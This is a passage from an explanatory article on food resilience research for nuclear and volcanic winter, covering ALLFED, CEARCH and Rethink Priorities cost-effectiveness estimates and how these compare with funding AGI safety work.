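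Factories would also need energy. *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production* (Varne, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that wind and solar output would fall by 59% in the first year after a large nuclear war and take more than a decade to recover fully. The study considered a future world powered entirely by renewable energy, with wind and solar providing 94% of the supply. Today's energy system would lose a smaller share of its output, but the problem will grow as countries replace fossil fuels. Varne and colleagues suggest wood, geothermal, nuclear, tidal and hydroelectric power as more reliable sources.

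### Nutrition and price

Rivers and colleagues count only calories and rely on Pham and colleagues for the claim that people could stay healthy. Pham and colleagues designed diets for each of their three periods and compared them with official recommendations. The diets contained enough protein, sometimes too much, but were often short of vitamins D, E and K. Vitamin D was severely low even in the best case for each period. Many people already lack vitamins D and E, so the researchers thought these shortages were survivable, and supplements could help. They assumed that trade and industry would continue and that people could get the full mix of foods.

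Poor people might not be able to afford a balanced diet. In an October 2025 preprint, Asal, García Martínez and colleagues looked for one costing less than $1 a day and could not find it. The diets they examined were severely short of vitamins A, C, D and E, two B vitamins, calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium in the first period, and later also lacked vitamins K, B6 and B12. Seaweed and bacterial protein contain many of the missing nutrients, but both would need extensive processing before people could eat them in large amounts. Bacterial protein would also be too expensive as a staple, at an estimated $1.65–2.81 for a day's calories. They conclude that low-income countries would need large amounts of food aid as well as trade, unless they could produce more resilient food themselves. Having enough food worldwide would therefore not by itself prevent mass starvation.

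### Two national studies

ALLFED's staff produced most of these estimates, so work by other researchers is a useful check. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could survive if every crop died at once and all trade stopped, but industry was undamaged. He did part of the work at the funder Open Philanthropy, and ALLFED staff commented on drafts, so the study is only partly independent. His scenario is worse for farming than a nuclear winter, but it leaves out the damage a nuclear war would do to factories.

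Richards found that bacteria fed on natural gas were the most promising option. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16% of its annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and more than 700 large plants costing $530 billion. The country probably has the materials and equipment makers to do this.

Time is the harder constraint. With strict rationing, US food stocks would last about 22 months after a disaster in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months after one in December. Fishing and wood sugar could stretch the September supply to about 26 months. Working with Synonym Bio, a company that helps finance and develop biological factories, Richards estimated that a plant would normally take about 50 months to start up, or 42 if engineers had already built a similar one. Emergency measures might reduce these times to 29 and 22 months. After a September disaster,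 the United States would therefore need both emergency measures and experience from earlier plants to start one before food ran out.

Richards's estimates cast serious doubt on ALLFED's growth rates. On his fastest schedule, new plants would produce almost nothing in the first year, whereas in the 2022 ALLFED study's projections they would meet 7–11% of the world's protein needs that year. He puts the cost of a 100,000-tonne plant at about $753 million. The ALLFED study started from a manufacturer's estimate of $251 million for a slightly larger plant, excluding the equipment for making oxygen. Richards's timing seems more reliable because it uses delivery times quoted by equipment makers. A delay would not overturn Rivers and colleagues' overall result, since each resilient food adds only 2 to 6 points without trade, but it would leave cold countries with fewer options.

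García Martínez and colleagues list New Zealand among the few countries that might feed themselves in the 150 Tg case without diverting animal feed. The country normally exports several times the food energy its people need, but much of this is dairy produce, which depends on imported fuel and fertilizer and on large processing plants. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023) therefore examines how well frost-resistant crops could feed the population if trade stopped.

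Using linear programming, Wilson and colleagues found that wheat and carrots could feed New Zealand on the least land. But the country's current output of frost-resistant crops would meet only 74% of its needs even without a nuclear winter. In the 150 Tg case, with yields down by 61%, that falls to 29%. Other crops and grass-fed animals would provide some food too, so the total shortfall would be less than 71%. Still, the figures show that a country with plenty of farmland could be growing the wrong crops when a disaster came. The researchers called on the government to study, before any war, how to fill the gap.

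### What has been tried and who has a plan

Farmers already grow seaweed and greenhouse crops commercially, and companies have developed gas-fed protein, mainly for animal feed. Nobody has shown that these industries could expand as fast as a disaster would require. In their 2025 review, García Martínez and colleagues still recommended trials of rapid seaweed farming, fast construction of greenhouses and a methane protein plant, and conversion of a paper mill to sugar production. They also recommended testing how well farmers could switch to unfamiliar crops. The 2026 growth-chamber experiment filled one basic gap, but only for three crops.

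Government planning was also at an early stage. The review describes proposals from researchers but names no government that had adopted a national plan for an ASRS. ALLFED and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, another research group, wrote a report on how Argentina could respond, and Boyd, Payne and colleagues made recommendations for New Zealand. A Norwegian proposal calls for the food and trade ministries to work with the civil protection and nuclear safety agencies. Some of the recommended steps are fairly ordinary, such as storing seed and spare machine parts, planning fuel rationing, and changing biofuel laws so that fuel producers can stop buying grain in an emergency.

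## Is preparation worth funding alongside AI safety?

Effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to look for the most useful way to spend money or time, usually compare causes by how much good one more dollar would do. This depends on more than the size of the problem, because donors may already be funding the best projects on a large problem while cheap, useful projects on a smaller one go unfunded. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all human tasks, was a bigger risk than crop failure, but argued that resilient foods were far more neglected.

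They compared resilient foods with AGI safety, the work of keeping artificial general intelligence from causing a catastrophe, because people who study existential risk generally ranked AGI safety as the top priority. If resilient foods did more good per dollar, they could be the highest priority instead. The team later said they hoped to attract new money to resilient foods rather than take it from AGI safety.

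### How a famine could damage the long-term future

The comparison includes harm to everyone who might ever live. By that measure, even a famine that killed billions would matter much less if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, so the argument for funding preparation depends on whether the famine could cause permanent damage.

Denkenberger and colleagues describe several ways an ASRS could do lasting harm to humanity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, because people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels and minerals, or because the climate is no longer as stable as it has been for the last 10,000 years. A later natural disaster could then kill the remaining survivors. Humanity could also die out more directly, because hunter-gatherers have no food stores, and people who do have stores might not learn to hunt and gather before they ran out. Even if civilization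 recovered, the trauma could make global totalitarianism more likely, or leave people with worse values that became permanent once someone built them into an AGI.

Nobody has seen a catastrophe on this scale, so estimates of the damage rely on judgement. Researchers surveyed by ALLFED thought, on average, that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated 30%, and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, had estimated 7%. Denkenberger has said his own estimate is lower than the survey average.

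The survey average and Sandberg's estimate differed far more for a sudden 10% loss of the world's harvest. The survey average was a 13% loss of humanity's potential, more than 400 times Sandberg's 0.03%. The 13% figure is hard to believe because the survey's examples of such a shock included Tambora's eruption, which did no obvious lasting damage to civilization.

### Two models of the same question

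The team built two Monte Carlo models with the same structure. Each repeats a calculation thousands of times, drawing every input at random from a range, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. Sandberg supplied the inputs for one model. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the other, based partly on the survey, which ALLFED had sent to 32 researchers. Only eight replied. Four were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper.

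These are the average inputs for nuclear war:

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 30% | 20% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Leaving out the ranges, the core of the calculation is a product:

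gain per dollar = yearly chance of war × share of the future lost × share of that loss averted × years of effect ÷ cost

With the survey model's averages, this is 0.006 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 20 ÷ $80 million, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar, so $80 million would make the long-term future about 1.5% better in expectation. This simplification omits a small deduction for moral hazard and the effect of 10% harvest losses, which would roughly double the result in the survey model but add almost nothing in Sandberg's.

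Sandberg's averages give a similar 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. He expected much less lasting damage from a war but assumed that preparation would stay useful almost four times as long.

Neither model has a separate input for the chance that a nuclear war does not cause a nuclear winter. Survey respondents had to account for that chance themselves when they estimated the damage from a war "involving thousands of nuclear weapons". Given the dispute over soot, anyone who assumed a nuclear winter was certain would have overstated the benefit of food preparedness.

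For AGI safety, the team adapted an earlier unpublished model. Its inputs imply about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next century. It assumes that about 500 safety researchers (range 90 to 1,000) will be working by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumes that each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws others into the field. These averages imply that spending $6 million makes the future about 0.001% better.

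Dividing the two simplified results gives a ratio of about 100 for nuclear war alone, while the paper reports 20 for the same $100 million programme with harvest losses included. Multiplying averages shows how the model works but does not reproduce its output, which depends heavily on extreme draws, such as a tiny research community in which each newcomer has a large effect. The team therefore considered the confidence levels more reliable than the ratios.

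Each ratio below is the good done by a dollar spent on resilient foods divided by the good done by a dollar spent on AGI safety, once AGI safety has received $3 billion. The confidence is the probability that resilient foods are the better use of money, if the model is right.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, in 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
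| Average of the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The published abstract gives these confidence levels, but the preprint's abstract gives slightly different ones. The top row is so high because the team assumed logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. Donors and volunteers had put less than $1 million into the work, so the next dollar would add a large benefit. Once total spending reached $10 million, the ratio of 400 would fall to about 40.

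Denkenberger and colleagues called the result robust because AGI safety came out ahead only after they set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey model and five in Sandberg's. They ran this test only on the top row, where resilient foods had the largest lead. They also changed only the food inputs, so the test doesn't show what would happen if AGI safety were more effective than they assumed.

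### What the reviewers questioned

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three specialists to evaluate the paper *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2023). They gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100.

The harshest reviewer objected that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing. The ratio could make a mediocre food programme look excellent because the AI programme beside it was poor. The team replied that the paper also charts absolute gains per dollar, which show resilient foods to be far more cost-effective than the last dollar Open Philanthropy spent. Those charts provide the missing comparison, but their figures depend on the same survey.

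The same reviewer criticised the lack of a discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of later costs and benefits. The team agreed that this needed more work. Discounting would reduce the value of the far future for both causes, so it probably weakens the claim that either is very cost-effective more than it weakens the ranking between them.

Cost is a more serious problem for the ranking. The reviewer found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the long-term harm from a nuclear war. The sum covers only research and planning before the disaster, and the team expected later spending on resilient foods to be much lower than on stored food. But they agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If preparation cost five times as much for the same benefit, the programme's average advantage would fall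 from 20 to 4 in the survey model and from 10 to 2 in Sandberg's.

The reviewer also described Sandberg's "expert model" as a survey of one person, a co-author. The team answered that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey model. That makes direct copying unlikely, but the two models have the same structure, so they still only weakly confirm each other.

Another reviewer asked whether the two risks were independent, as the models assume. The team acknowledged many possible links, including AI in nuclear command systems and a war that destroyed chip factories, but said modelling them was beyond the paper's scope.

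### A near-term estimate

A donor who distrusts calculations about the far future can ask instead how many deaths preparation would prevent. In CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Stan Pinsent estimated the value of a pilot project for a single resilient food. He counted benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death:

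98 billion DALYs × 0.87 × 0.00025 × 0.0066 × 17 years ÷ $23 million ≈ 0.10 DALYs averted per dollar

The 98 billion is the total harm from an ASRS, and 0.87 is the share of it that the project could still affect after the delay in carrying it out. The yearly chance of an ASRS is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. The pilot would reduce the harm by 0.66%, mainly by making governments more likely to use the food and helping them produce more of it. Its results would stay useful for about 17 years.

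CEARCH calculated that the pilot is about 14 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity. GiveWell estimates that one of these charities saves a life for about $4,000, while CEARCH's inputs imply roughly $390 per expected death averted by the pilot. The $390 figure averages over about a 0.4% chance of preventing some 16 million deaths and a very large chance of preventing none. When CEARCH allowed for uncertainty in its inputs, it found a 53% chance that the pilot would be less cost-effective than a GiveWell charity and an 18% chance that it would be at least ten times as cost-effective.

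The cost is disputable here too, this time in ALLFED's favour. In 2023, ALLFED estimated that converting a small university paper plant to sugar production would cost about $2.2 million, a tenth of CEARCH's figure. Governments would probably learn less about rapid expansion from a plant that size, but the project could be equally good value even if they learned much less.

Vasco Grilo, who had made his own estimate of deaths from nuclear famine, challenged the probability. CEARCH had combined three forecasts of the chance that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter: 60%, 9% and 0.04%. Its method gave 20%, close to the ordinary average. Grilo preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts more influence:

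odds = (1.5 × 0.098 × 0.00036)^(1/3) ≈ 0.037, or a probability of 3.6%

With that change alone, the pilot would be about 2.5 times as good as a GiveWell charity. Grilo argued that such methods had performed better on large sets of past forecasts. Pinsent replied that he had only three forecasts, two of them made in-house. He added that using such a low probability would be overconfident when some experts considered nuclear winter almost inevitable.

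Grilo's other figures suggest a smaller correction. His model, which starts from the amount of soot instead of assuming that nuclear winter either happens or doesn't, implies that famine would kill 4.4% of people after a large nuclear war, compared with 6.2% from CEARCH's inputs. If the pilot's value were proportional to expected deaths, the estimate of 14 would fall to about 10. The true adjustment is probably larger, because some of the deaths in Grilo's model may come from milder famines, in which CEARCH assumed that new foods would make little difference.

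### Policy work and volcanoes

Pinsent's deeper study, CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (July 2024), reached a higher figure for a different kind of project, a campaign to persuade governments to plan for food distribution, continued trade and changes in farming. It estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert an expected 6,000 deaths, making it about 30 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity. Policy experts CEARCH consulted gave a two-person, five-year campaign a 25% chance of a significant breakthrough in one country.

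In 2023, CEARCH had attributed more than 95% of the danger to nuclear winter, but its later study also found that most of the risk came from volcanoes. The later study counted any event that cools the land by at least 1°C and put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 400. Nuclear winters would do more damage per event, but most of the expected harm came from cooling of 1–4°C, where sharing and redirecting ordinary food could prevent mass famine.

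ALLFED objected that CEARCH had underestimated the chance of nuclear war, the number of warheads and the soot. Of these, the soot matters most. When Pinsent limited the analysis to wars with more than 1,000 detonations, cooling in a fairly severe outcome (the 75th percentile) rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. When he used soot estimates closer to those of the university scientists, it rose to 3°C. Whether volcanoes rank above nuclear war therefore depends on which soot estimates are right.

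ALLFED also defended research as the foundation for policy work. Pinsent agreed that advocates needed research, but still advised donors to put the next dollar into advocacy. Grilo thought 30 was too high and proposed about 4. This was partly because CEARCH's death rates for mild cooling would imply about 27 million deaths after Tambora, far more than anyone recorded. Pinsent answered that few people in 1815 depended on imported food, and that chroniclers could have missed a famine spread across many countries.

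### The comparison in 2026

CEARCH left out effects on the long-term future, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2022 paper's ratios for AGI safety, which are now out of date. In the second half of 2026, a co-author of that paper argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the comparison had still changed little. AGI might arrive much sooner, which makes safety work more valuable and leaves fewer years in which food preparations could be useful. But AGI safety would receive far more than the $3 billion assumed in 2022, so each extra dollar would achieve less, and the yearly risk of nuclear war had risen.

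These changes have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Denkenberger and colleagues accepted in 2022 that AGI would cut short the benefits of today's food plans, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If AGI arrived in ten years, the useful period in the survey model would halve, and the advantage of the 100 millionth dollar would fall from 6 to about 3. In Sandberg's model, the period would shrink from 75 years to 10, and the advantage would fall from 4 to below 1, even with the higher war risk he assumed in the early years.

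If the chance of an AI catastrophe were also twice the 5% in the model, both ratios would halve again. Under logarithmic returns, total spending on AGI safety would then have to reach about $12 billion, four times the original assumption, to restore the survey model's ratio, and roughly $30–45 billion to restore the ratio in Sandberg's model. The 2026 argument included no figure for current spending, so it doesn't show that spending has risen enough. A higher risk of war would strengthen the case for preparation, and ALLFED argues that competition over AI may be raising that risk, but the yearly risk would have to double just to offset the shorter period in the survey model.

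Outside estimates are less favourable to food than the 2022 paper. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent 15 to 20 hours assessing a project to demonstrate rapid food production. She estimated that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points this way would cost about $260 million, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The survey model's averages imply about $0.5 million for the same reduction, some 500 times cheaper. For AGI safety, the 2022 model's median was about $250 million, and a 2026 estimate made largely with language models was $120 million. By these figures, food and AI safety are roughly equal in cost-effectiveness, or AI safety is about twice as cost-effective. The author who defended the comparison in 2026 also acknowledged that outside analyses found the two closer to equal.

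In about 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed several organisations focused on the long-term future. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates of cost overruns and of how much its work would help in a disaster, but still found the case for having an organisation in this area "relatively solid".

### ALLFED's funding

ALLFED has relied heavily on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn donates. By June 2022 the fund had provided nearly $1.3 million. In 2025, ALLFED reported a "significant reduction" in that support, although Longview, another funder, was paying for a project to engage with US policymakers. Denkenberger launched an emergency appeal for $800,000, the group's first in eight years, and warned that without new money ALLFED would have to halve its budget. He also noted that donors' priorities were shifting towards AI safety. When Jesse Richardson, a donor, asked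 why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding the group, ALLFED replied that it had received no direct reason.

The projects that need funding are small. In November 2025, Juan García asked for further donations to ALLFED in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*. ALLFED listed $80,000 for research on surviving a nuclear war that also destroys most infrastructure, $30,000 to demonstrate ways of meeting basic needs after such a collapse, and at least $60,000 for policy work. The policy project would cost about a hundredth of the 2022 model's figure for one AGI safety researcher's career.
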